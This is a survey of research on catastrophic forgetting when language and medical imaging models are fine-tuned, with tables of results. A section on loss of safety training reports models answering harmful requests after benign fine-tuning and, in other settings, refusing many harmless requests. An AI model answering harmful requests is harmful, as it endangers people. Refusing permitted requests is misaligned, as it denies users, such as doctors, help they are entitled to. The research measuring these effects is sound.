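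Several studies suggest that forgetting is a modest problem for large pre-trained models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right across several model sizes and stages of training. Training a basic pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason led to low to moderate forgetting, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Small amounts of further fine-tuning on a model that already followed instructions changed few answers in either direction. Abro and Tahir also counted more improvements (55) than losses (30). In experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, most training settings stayed below the level of change at which helpfulness collapsed.

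Harmon's results are less reassuring for larger amounts of fine-tuning on finished models, where the effects were mixed and better-controlled studies are needed. Companies do this kind of fine-tuning when they adapt a finished model to a specialist field with a large collection of their own data.

Experiments that compare model sizes directly disagree.

| Study | Weights | What the study compared | Effect of size |
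|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Relative fall in test scores | Larger models lost more |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Rise in loss on pre-training text | Larger models lost less |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Old-test scores at equal new-task accuracy | Same trade-off at every size |
| *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* | 1.5 to 14 billion | Performance after standard LoRA fine-tuning | The 14-billion model ended below the 1.5-billion one |
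| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion | Earlier behaviour at equal KL divergence | Larger models lost less |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies held different things constant. A larger model starts with more ability, so it can lose more points on a test and still finish ahead of a smaller one. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when the model performed best on held-out new text, which avoids the damage from training too long. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task, which is closest to the situation of a developer whose updated product must meet a target. In that comparison, larger models started out better, but their size did not protect them from forgetting. High accuracy on the chemistry questions came with substantial losses at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

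None of these comparisons went beyond 32 billion weights. Kimi K2.6, a current open model, has about a trillion, according to Abro and Tahir. Bethune and colleagues used results from models with up to 334 million weights to predict forgetting in models two to four times that size. Their predictions of the larger models' later loss were within 1% on average. Predicting forgetting at a trillion weights from results at 32 billion would mean extrapolating much further, and the published studies don't yet agree on whether forgetting rises or falls as models get larger.

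## Language models fine-tuned for medicine

Fine-tuning a language model for medicine can damage medical skills it learned in earlier rounds of training, general abilities such as arithmetic, and its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have measured these losses, mostly in separate experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Whether a developer should accept the damage depends on how much medical ability fine-tuning adds, and the answer has changed as general models have improved.

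### Loss of earlier biomedical tasks

In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten biomedical text tasks, one after another. The model had to answer research questions with yes, no or maybe, check scientific and health claims, identify relations between genes, chemicals, drugs and diseases, classify sentences and drug reviews, and label COVID-19 articles by topic. Most experiments used T5-base, an older model with 222 million weights, and at most 1,000 training examples per task. After training on each task, Zeng and colleagues tested the model on all the tasks so far. They ran the whole sequence in eight different orders.

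A model trained on all ten tasks together averaged 76%. A model trained on one task at a time averaged between 19% and 36% after the last task, depending on the task order. The table gives averages over the eight orders.

| Method | Accuracy over all ten tasks at the end | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, one task at a time | 28.5% | −46.1 |
| O-LoRA | 42.1% | −34.4 |
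| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.1% | −26.3 |
| Replay | 60.3% | −10.7 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 70.9% | −4.3 |
| Adapters | 72.5% | not reported |
| Joint training on all tasks | 76.1% | does not apply |

With only five stored examples of each earlier task, replay and gradient episodic memory (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's sign-checking method) cut the average loss from 46 points to 11 and 4, respectively. A cruder penalty that treats every weight alike reached an average accuracy of 59%, better than elastic weight consolidation. O-LoRA gives each task its own LoRA matrices and discourages them from overlapping with earlier ones. It trained only about 1% as many weights as plain fine-tuning and still lost 34 points.

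Adapters, a separate-parameter method that inserts small extra layers for each task, came closest to joint training. Once deployed, the software needs a way to choose the right layers for each question.

Using replay to reduce forgetting took roughly four to nine times as much processor time as plain fine-tuning, depending on the model. On T5-base, joint training took only about twice as much as plain fine-tuning and gave the best accuracy, so a developer who still has all the old data may do better to retrain on the old and new data together.

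Hospitals often lack that option. Privacy rules can stop them from pooling records, and Zeng and colleagues describe an arrangement in which hospitals pass the model from one to the next but keep their own records. Storing even five examples could be a problem if they are patient records. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because all ten data sets in the benchmark are public.

The ranking of the remedies changed with the model. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on two Qwen models, using only one task order and half as many passes through each task's data. Gradient episodic memory scored 69% on T5-base, but 56% on the Qwen model with 4 billion weights and 38% on the one with 0.6 billion. Plain fine-tuning scored 23% on T5-base and 41% on the smaller Qwen model. A developer who moves to a new base model can't assume that the old remedy will still work.

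Forgetting was worst for labelling articles by topic and milder for tasks with a fixed choice of answers. The scoring probably explains part of this. A set of topic labels counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels exactly, whereas a model that has completely forgotten a yes-or-no task can still get about half the answers right by guessing.

Training also made the model worse at tasks it had not yet been trained on. Before training on each new task, Zeng and colleagues compared the partly trained model with the original T5-base on that task. Under plain fine-tuning, the partly trained model scored 21 to 33 points lower on average, and none of the remedies made much difference. One possible reason is that the model had learned to reply with the labels of its earlier tasks. A developer who retests only the tasks in the training sequence would miss this loss.

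### Loss of skills with medical images

Vision-language models forget earlier medical tasks too. In *An Empirical Analysis of Continual Learning for Heterogeneous Medical Visual Question Answering*, Shaaban, Saleem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on five tasks in turn: assigning an image to one category, assigning it several labels, locating findings, counting cells, and writing a report. The images came from 19 public data sets and covered eight kinds of imaging. They used LoRA and tried three task orders.

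Forgetting here means the share of the model's best score on a task that it had lost by the end of training. When the tasks were ordered from easy to hard, the model lost 94% of its best score on single-category tasks and 88% on multi-label tasks with plain fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation reduced those losses to 40% and 47%. Replay with up to 100 stored examples per task reduced them to 50% and 35%.

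Another method, knowledge distillation, trains the model to keep its predictions close to those of its previous version. In two of the three orders, it showed no forgetting on locating findings, but its accuracy on that task was also zero. Even joint training scored only 0.16 out of 1 on this task, so these results are weak evidence about forgetting.

Report writing caused much of the interference. After learning to write reports, most versions of the model gave long answers even to questions that called for short ones, and earlier tasks suffered more when the model learned report writing early. This looks like spurious forgetting, because a model might still recognise a disease but fail the test by describing the image at length. Shaaban and colleagues didn't try to recover the old scores with a little retraining, so it is unclear how much knowledge the model had kept.

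Elastic weight consolidation gave the most consistent protection in this study, but it was one of the weaker methods in the text benchmark. The two experiments differ in their models and tasks, and in whether the penalty covered all the weights or only the LoRA matrices. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so for now a good result in one medical setting is weak evidence about how a method will perform in another.

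### Loss of arithmetic

Medical training can also damage skills unrelated to medicine. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B first on general instructions, then on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), then on questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), and finally on reading comprehension. They used LoRA, made one pass through each data set and averaged the results of three runs.

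The medical stage raised the model's score on medical exam questions from 55.5% to 59.4% but cut its arithmetic score from 76.6% to 44.1%. Abro and Tahir saw an even steeper fall in another Qwen model after training on medical exam questions.

Bach and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by leaving out some of the training examples. They used the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would pull on the model's weights. For each batch of 32 examples, their program works as follows:

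1. It calculates the model's loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 22 examples remain.
2. It calculates the gradient for each remaining example and measures its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components.
3. It finds the median length and trains on the examples closest to it. These make up a fifth of the original batch, or about six examples.

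Examples with very large gradients tended to have short answers. In a sample of 10,000 general instructions, answers in the group with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. The model had learned to answer at length, so training it on a one-word answer required a large change. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples push the model back toward its state before instruction and safety training. Their measurements of gradient direction support this idea only modestly. The method also increases training time by about 50%.

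With this selection, the medical stage lowered the arithmetic score by only 2.5 points. But it raised the medical score by just 0.4 points, so the model learned almost no medicine. The table compares the methods on Qwen3-4B before and after the medical stage.

| Method | Arithmetic | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.6% → 44.1% | 55.5% → 59.4% |
| Random choice of examples | 76.6% → 53.4% | 55.2% → 58.3% |
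| Penalty on KL divergence | 73.7% → 47.7% | 55.5% → 59.3% |
| O-LoRA | 77.2% → 68.2% | 55.2% → 59.1% |
| Selection by gradient size | 69.9% → 67.4% | 54.7% → 55.1% |

O-LoRA struck a better balance at this point, because it kept the full medical gain and lost 9 points on arithmetic. After the reading-comprehension stage, selection by gradient size was ahead on arithmetic again, at 61.8% against 52.9% for O-LoRA, but its medical score had returned to its level before medical training, 54.7%. The 2.5-point figure is also uncertain, because the arithmetic scores behind it had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the three runs.

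The other two models in the study lost less, and most of the loss was temporary. In Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights, the medical stage cut the arithmetic score from 67.1% to 55.3%, but it recovered to 64.5% after the reading-comprehension stage. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, the score fell from 23.4% to 15.0%, then rose to 24.6%. Training on reading comprehension is unlikely to reteach arithmetic, so much of the ability had probably survived the medical stage. On Qwen2.5, the penalty on KL divergence prevented the drop altogether and kept the medical gain, although it had done little for Qwen3.

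GSM8K consists of short school maths exercises, whereas calculating a drug dose may involve body weight, kidney function, unit conversions and a safe maximum. Hospital software could also use a calculator for the arithmetic. A drop in a model's GSM8K score is therefore a reason to test dosing, but it doesn't measure how often the model would get a dose wrong. MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculations, is a more relevant test. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.44 out of 1 on it for a wide range of models working without a calculator. Bach and colleagues did not use MedCalc-Bench, so the effect of their medical training on clinical calculation is unknown.

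### Loss of safety training

Developers usually train a chat model to decline requests for help with serious harm before they release it. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when every new example is harmless. A hospital or company that adapts a model in good faith may miss this change if its tests cover only the new task.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety training as the old task and the customer's fine-tuning as the new one. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked dangerous, included to keep the model from learning to refuse too much. They then fine-tuned separate copies on mathematics problems, film reviews and programming. They gave each copy harmful requests from three collections and used another model to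 judge whether the replies were unsafe.

All the fine-tuning data in this part of the experiment were harmless. The model gave unsafe replies to 66% of the harmful requests after plain fine-tuning on mathematics, 46% after programming, and 6% after film reviews.

The most dependable remedy was Dark Experience Replay, which stores a small number of safety prompts and the scores the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the new model's scores close to the stored ones. With safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, fewer than 1% of replies were unsafe on all three tasks. Accuracy on the new tasks dropped slightly, for instance from 24.8% to 22.0% in mathematics. With elastic weight consolidation, 45% of replies were still unsafe after the mathematics training.

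This protection made the model refuse more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues measured this in a harder version of the experiment, in which a small part of the customer's data was harmful. Dark Experience Replay kept unsafe replies below 6%, but the model refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning.

Testing how damage builds up and whether the order of updates matters requires more than one round of fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models, Mistral with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion, on three tasks in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing computer code, summarising German news and answering science questions, each with 5,000 training examples. They measured safety with 240 harmful requests and excessive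 caution with 500 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Plain fine-tuning left both models less safe than they started, whatever the order of the training stages. The average rate of harmful replies rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order. Training Llama on science questions first raised its rate only to 10.4% right after that stage, but the rate averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. Testing one update on its own may therefore do little to predict its effect on a model with a different training history.

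Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 safety examples to each task's training data and compared two ways of learning from them. In one, they trained the model on the safe answers supplied with the examples. In the other, a penalty kept the model's token scores close to those of the original model, as in Dark Experience Replay. The table gives averages over the three task orders in which they tested every variant.

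| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Practice on supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
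| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original model preserves its faults along with its strengths. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on supplied answers made both models safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Combining the two methods kept harmful replies low in all six orders, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. Scores on code, summaries and science questions hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss both the loss of safety and the extra refusals.

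Plain fine-tuning also cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 72.4% to 11.1%. Part of what the safety test counts as forgetting is therefore a general drop in refusals, which some users would welcome. Doctors have legitimate reasons to ask about overdoses, poisons and self-harm, so refusing to answer them is also a failure. A medical test of safety training needs to include both harmful and harmless requests.

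Neither of these studies used medical data, but Bach and colleagues included the medical exam questions in their training sequence, which weakened safety in all three of their models. The rate of harmful replies, averaged over the four training stages, was 36.7% for Qwen2.5 and 44.2% for Llama 3.1. Choosing examples by gradient size reduced these averages to 10.2% and 18.3%. The averages don't show how much damage the medical stage did. Two of the four stages taught short answers to exam questions and reading passages, so the format of the answers may matter more than their subject.

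### Medical models against general models

Developers accept these risks because they expect a medical model to be better at medicine. An early comparison, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024), found that most medical models had no consistent advantage on medical questions over the general models they were built from.

Newer medical models do better. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on up to 30 sets of medical tasks, including exam questions, calculations, patients' questions and simulated consultations. Six were medical models from the MedGemma, Baichuan and AntAngelMed families, and they almost always outperformed their base models. The study left out older medical models as outdated, so the result describes recent models from well-equipped developers and doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

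Smaller studies of the same model family found similar results. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared MedGemma 4B with the general model Gemma 3 4B, using the same prompts and settings. The medical version answered 53.3% of the questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than the general one. Giving the models relevant passages from a medical collection along with each question, which avoids retraining, produced no significant gain for either. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning also raised the average score of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on medical question sets from 74.7% to 81.0%.

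Fine-tuning doesn't always help, even on medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine, on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of the models' internal parts suggested that fine-tuning had made the model's existing knowledge less useful by putting too much weight on the parts that respond to jargon, without reorganising that knowledge.

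How researchers mark answers can change the result of such comparisons. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models and small models more often ignored formatting instructions and gave correct answers in an unexpected form, so they wrote a marking program that accepts several forms. A stricter program would have made the medical models look worse at medicine. But lenient marking hides a real weakness, because hospital software that requires a single code or a "yes" may be unable to process a paragraph.

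The result also depends on which general model the medical model is compared with. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that MedGemma-4B improved on its base model by about 17%, and BioMed-R1-8B, another medical model, improved on its base by about 20%. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average of all the models compared. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller general model, also beat several larger medical models. Developers can choose any of these models, so a medical model's gain over an older base may matter little.

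General models also led the rankings by Warner and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on tasks with answers that a program can check, and GPT-5.2 came first on open-ended tasks. Results were closer between the medical model Baichuan M3 and a general Qwen3 model of the same size, 235 billion weights. On the checkable tasks, Baichuan M3 scored 0.598 and the Qwen3 model 0.603, where the score is a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 led by 0.568 to 0.516. Medical training may therefore help more with advice and explanation than with exam questions, though one pair of models can't establish that. Other models judged the open-ended answers, and their judgments may have favored a certain style.

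All these comparisons use test questions. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence from everyday clinical practice.

### The case for small, specialised models

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a hospital has one well-defined task and wants to run a small model itself. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) tested models on matching patients' narratives to codes in the International Classification of Diseases. Two medical models with 7 and 8 billion weights beat the best general model, a version of ChatGPT, on every measure. The biggest gains were on a score that counts every diagnosis equally, however rare. When the models could suggest ten diagnoses, the medical ones scored almost ten points higher on average. So fine-tuning can help with rare conditions when the training data include them.

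Cost is a weaker argument for fine-tuning a small model. Running GPT-5 once on the 1,514 test cases cost just over $40, or roughly three cents a case. A small model is cheaper to run, but the hospital or its supplier also has to pay for training, testing and later updates.

A hospital can protect privacy by running an open model on its own computers, with or without fine-tuning, so that patient records never leave the building. Fine-tuning becomes attractive if the models small enough for the hospital's equipment aren't accurate enough without it. Buskila's result suggests that it can bring a useful gain in a model with 4 billion weights.

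Most models in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* did poorly on a set of Chinese medical questions, probably because their training text was mainly English. Medical models built on Qwen, which was trained on more Chinese text, did better. Fine-tuning on local records could teach a model the abbreviations and phrasing that doctors in one country use, but this result suggests starting with a base model that already handles the language well.

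A developer could measure what medical fine-tuning improves and what it damages by testing the medical model and its base model on the same medical tasks, general skills and safety requests. The published comparisons mostly score medical ability, while the studies of forgetting mostly test models that are unsuitable for clinics. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a better general model appears, because keeping the medical advantage requires fine-tuning the new model. Doctors who have learned the old model's weak points will then face different ones.

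## Medical imaging models updated for new hospitals, scanners and diseases

Developers update medical imaging models in two common situations. In the first, the diagnoses stay the same but the images come from a new source, such as another hospital or scanner. *Continual learning in medical image analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a domain-incremental scenario. In the second, the developer adds new diseases to those the model can recognise, which researchers call class-incremental learning. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* (Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lung-scan model that, after an update for Covid-19, might no longer detect damage from bacterial pneumonia.

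Adding new diseases tends to cause more forgetting than adding new hospitals or scanners. While the model trains on the new diseases, the correct answer is never an old disease, so the model learns to predict only the new ones.

### White blood cells from four laboratories

Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning*, trained classifiers on four image collections, one after another, to test the effect of changing the image source while keeping the categories the same. The classifiers had to tell apart three types of white blood cell. Two collections show blood smears and two show bone marrow, and the laboratories used different microscopes and magnifications. The collections ranged from 592 to 15,823 training images, and each had 150 test images.

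Kumari and colleagues compared four pre-trained networks. ResNet50 was trained on ordinary photographs, while RetCCL and two foundation models, CTransPath and UNI, were trained on pathology images. The researchers froze each network and trained only a few small layers on top, which use the network's numerical description of an image to classify it as one of three cell types.

With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the first collection fell sharply as these layers were trained on the later ones. The table gives averages over four orderings of the collections. Backward transfer here is the average change in accuracy over every later stage, not just the last. Joint training on all four collections is the upper bound.

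| Network | Plain fine-tuning: accuracy | Plain fine-tuning: backward transfer | Proposed remedy: accuracy | Proposed remedy: backward transfer | Joint training: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | −35.1 | 77.9% | −6.6 | 87.9% |
| RetCCL | 67.8% | −28.4 | 84.0% | −4.7 | 91.4% |
| CTransPath | 68.6% | −29.0 | 89.6% | −2.6 | 92.1% |
| UNI | 80.3% | −17.1 | 90.5% | −2.9 | 92.8% |

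UNI lost the least but still lost 17 points. Its weights never changed, so it produced the same description of an old image after every update. All the forgetting happened in the small layers that use that description. A better foundation model therefore reduced this kind of forgetting but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't show how much UNI would forget if a developer fine-tuned UNI's weights.

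Backward transfer also depended on the order of training. With UNI, it was −10 points when the collections alternated between bone marrow and blood, and −22 points when training went from the smallest collection to the largest.

The remedy imitates old data without storing any images:

1. After training on a collection, the program groups the network's descriptions of the images into ten clusters and stores only the centre of each.
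2. During the next update, it generates artificial descriptions scattered around the stored centres.
3. The previous version of the classifier labels these descriptions, which make up half of every training batch.
4. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the new classifier's predictions close to those of the previous version.

Most of the benefit came from the generated descriptions. With UNI, the descriptions alone raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 89.8%, while the penalty alone raised it only to 81.1%. Replaying 40 stored images gave 85.7%, though Kumari and colleagues note that storing more images might work better.

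On ResNet50, a faster variant of gradient episodic memory had a positive backward transfer of 5 points, but only because it had initially learned the collections poorly. Its average accuracy was 65%.

With UNI, the remaining gap between the remedy and joint training is 2.3 points, or about 14 of the 600 test images. One of the four collections contains 36 cell types, but Kumari and colleagues used only three of those types because some collections had too few examples of the others. The experiment therefore does not show whether the remedy protects a model's ability to recognise rare cells.

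### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation needs neither old images nor imitations of them. During the new training, it minimises

loss on new data + λ × Σ *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the old data depend on that weight. Developers usually estimate it by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over the old examples. They can then delete the examples and keep only *F*ᵢ and θᵢ\* for each weight.

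*EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging* (Harit, Prew and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the formula. Earlier training has minimized the old loss, so a small change to the weights in any direction raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the change. Fisher information approximates how steeply the loss rises. The penalty therefore approximates the old loss, but less accurately as the weights move further from their earlier values.

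The usual version also treats each weight separately, which can rule out the best solution. Take the earlier model with two weights, where *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 fit the old example (inputs 1 and 1, answer 2) but not the new one (inputs 1 and 0, answer 0). The old answer depends equally on both weights, so each has a Fisher information of 1. With λ = 1, elastic weight consolidation minimises

*a*² + (*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)²

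The minimum is at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. The model outputs 0.5 for the new example instead of 0, and 1.5 for the old example instead of 2. A larger λ brings the output for the old example closer to 2 but pushes the output for the new example further from 0. The weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would fit both examples, but the penalty grows as *b* moves away from 1, even though that move would make up for the fall in *a*.

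On the white blood cells, elastic weight consolidation barely helped. With UNI it reached 80.9%, compared with 80.3% for plain fine-tuning.

### Generated scans and patient privacy

Replay works better in most of these experiments, but it requires old data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe restrict the use of patient records. According to Babendererde and colleagues, developers typically can't store scans from different hospitals in one place and can use them only for a limited time. Hospitals keep scans for patient care, so the difficulty for developers is often getting permission to keep copies and train on them again.

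*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes two substitutes for stored images: summaries of a network's internal descriptions, as in the white blood cell study, and artificial images. Harit and colleagues combined artificial images with elastic weight consolidation. They generated the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. They trained the model on each task's scans and diagnoses so that it could later produce scans of a chosen disease. During each update, they mixed equal numbers of new and generated scans, using 256 generated scans per earlier task, and applied the penalty on weight changes.

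The experiments tested the method on a small image classifier. The table shows results on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Forgetting is the drop from a model's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy, averaged over tasks. DER++ is a version of Dark Experience Replay that trains on both the correct labels of stored images and the old model's scores for them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
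|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 64.8% | 26.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.5% | 19.4 |
| DER++ (stored images) | 73.2% | 13.8 |
| Generated images and elastic weight consolidation | 76.4% | 10.9 |
| Joint training | 79.1% | 0 |

After the last task, accuracy on the first was 65.7% with the combined method and 43.8% with plain fine-tuning.

The advantage over stored images is less certain than the paper suggests. According to the abstract, the method reduces forgetting by more than 30% compared with DER++, but a fall from 13.8 to 10.9 points is a reduction of 21%. In a separate experiment that tested the method with parts removed, the full version had 13.7 points of forgetting on CheXpert, about the same as DER++ in the main comparison. That experiment does suggest that both parts help, since forgetting rose to 18.9 points without the weight penalty and to 21.1 without the generated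 images.

Harit and colleagues describe the method as privacy preserving because it stores no real scans. However, diffusion models can memorise and reproduce training images, so a hospital would need to check the generated scans against the real ones. A generator trained on few examples of a rare disease may also produce poor or repetitive images of it, even though the classifier most needs extra training images for rare diseases.

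Hospitals can also use federated learning, in which each one trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends only the weights to a central server. This avoids pooling the scans, but the model can still forget if the hospitals' data change over time. Babendererde and colleagues simulated differences between hospitals and changes over time by adding dark spots, threads and other flaws to images of prostate tissue. Flaws that hurt the model more when only some hospitals had them also caused more forgetting when they later appeared at all the hospitals. A moderate mix of differences between hospitals and changes over time sometimes gave better results than either alone, possibly because the early variety helped the model generalise.

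### The cost of remembering

*Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Ralescu, 2026) compared ten methods on 100,000 small images of bowel tissue and found that storing images gave the best results. The models learned nine tissue types in three steps: first fat, background and debris; then immune cells, mucus and muscle; and finally normal bowel lining, the connective tissue around tumours, and tumours.

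DualPrompt was the strongest method that stored no images. It freezes a pre-trained network and trains small sets of numbers, called prompts, that alter how the network processes an image.

| | DER++ | DualPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 500 | None |
| Average accuracy | 94.77% | 88.97% |
| Forgetting (points) | 3.66 | 7.70 |
| Graphics memory | 52 GB | 7.4 GB |
| Training time | 17 hours 44 minutes | 55 minutes |

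DER++ needed about 7 times the memory and 19 times the training time of DualPrompt, but the two methods differed in more than replay. Wu and colleagues trained an entire ResNet-18 network for DER++, with 50 passes through the data, and used a different, frozen network with 5 passes for DualPrompt. The additional passes probably explain much of the extra time. DER++ did need long training, though. With 20 passes and the same number of stored images, its accuracy averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across three runs.

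The benefit is also uncertain. With only three runs of each method, the difference in accuracy was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). On a second collection, with 7,180 images from 50 patients, DER++ was again more accurate (95.2% against 91.0%), but forgetting was about equal (1.8 and 1.5 points).

Elastic weight consolidation performed very badly when models had to learn new tissue types. One version averaged 29.6% accuracy and lost 74.5 points on earlier types. The method penalises changes to old weights, but it doesn't give the model any examples of the old types to compare with the new ones.

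Wu and colleagues consider DualPrompt's pattern of errors more favourable for clinical use because it confused normal lining with tumour, in either direction, only 3 times, compared with 13 for DER++. But DualPrompt recognised only 1,166 of the 1,433 tumour images, while DER++ recognised 1,414. DualPrompt put most of the tumours it missed in categories other than normal lining, such as debris, so the count of 3 doesn't include them. The models also learned tumours in the last step, so the comparison doesn't test whether later training would make them forget tumours, which is the loss that would matter most to patients.

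Replaying stored images helps little if their labels are incomplete. In *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024) taught chest X-ray models new diseases in five steps. An X-ray can show several diseases, but the labels at each step covered only that step's diseases, so an old image could teach the model that a disease was absent when it was only unlabelled. On CheXpert, replay reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55 for plain fine-tuning and 0.78 for joint training. Using the previous model to fill in labels for the old diseases gave 0.69.

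### Updating a brain-scan foundation model

In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) retrained the foundation model itself. Their model, Alcmaeon, compresses a brain scan into a code and reconstructs the scan from it, so it can learn from scans that aren't labelled with diagnoses. They pre-trained it on scans mostly of healthy people, then trained it in turn on healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and brain tumours. In all, they used more than 425,000 scans and maps derived from scans.

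They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a fall of 10 decibels means the average squared error has grown tenfold. By the end of the tumour stage, plain fine-tuning had lowered quality on the earlier kinds of scan by 5.93 decibels from its peak, roughly a fourfold increase in squared error. Adding the elastic weight consolidation penalty made forgetting worse, with a fall of 10.20 decibels.

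Their own method limited the fall to 0.03 decibels. After each stage, it freezes the modules that contributed most to processing that stage's scans. By the end, it had frozen 63 of the 149 modules that encode and reconstruct scans, and each further update would leave less of the network free to learn. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) found a related trade-off in models that outline structures in gynaecological scans. Training only the layers near the network's narrow middle mostly preserved performance on earlier tasks but taught the model little about the new one, while training more layers improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting.

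The amount of forgetting Mamalakis and colleagues found depended on how they measured quality. The figures above exclude the easily reconstructed background around the brain. With the background included, the fall for elastic weight consolidation was 3.22 decibels instead of 10.20. This method looked fairly stable partly because it had learned the tumour scans poorly, reaching 19.3 decibels on them compared with 24.5 for plain fine-tuning. A second measure, structural similarity, was almost uninformative on two of the earlier groups of scans, where all three methods scored above 0.997 out of 1. With the background removed, the module-freezing method ranked last on the same measure.

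Some updated models got worse at reconstruction but remained useful for diagnosis. Mamalakis and colleagues trained new classifiers on the updated models' internal features to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy was 74.3% with the module-freezing method and 72.4% with each of the other two, a difference smaller than the spread in the results. Even the model whose reconstruction error had increased tenfold kept features useful for this diagnosis. Using those features required a new classifier, so a diagnostic product built on the old features could fail after such an update.

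The methods differed more in predicting how patients would fare after brain surgery. With one type of scan, accuracy was 75% for module freezing, 59% for plain fine-tuning and 44% for elastic weight consolidation. But this test had only 49 patients, and the ranking changed with some conventional scans.

### UNICON and the frozen chest CT model

A developer can also freeze the entire foundation model and train separate parts for each new task. In *UNICON*, Qazi, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) did this with CT-CLIP, a model that detects diseases in chest CT scans. They used LoRA matrices and other add-on parts to extend it to head and neck cancer, and the software selects which parts to use for each task. They claim that the model can take on new tasks, parts of the body and types of scan without catastrophic forgetting.

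The design supports this claim better than the experiments do. If the original weights never change and the software switches off every add-on, the chest model must give the same answers as before. But Qazi and colleagues report no scores for chest diseases after the extension, and their comparison of the original and extended models only marks the ability as present in both. They also didn't test how often the software selects the wrong add-on, which could cause errors even if the original weights are unchanged.

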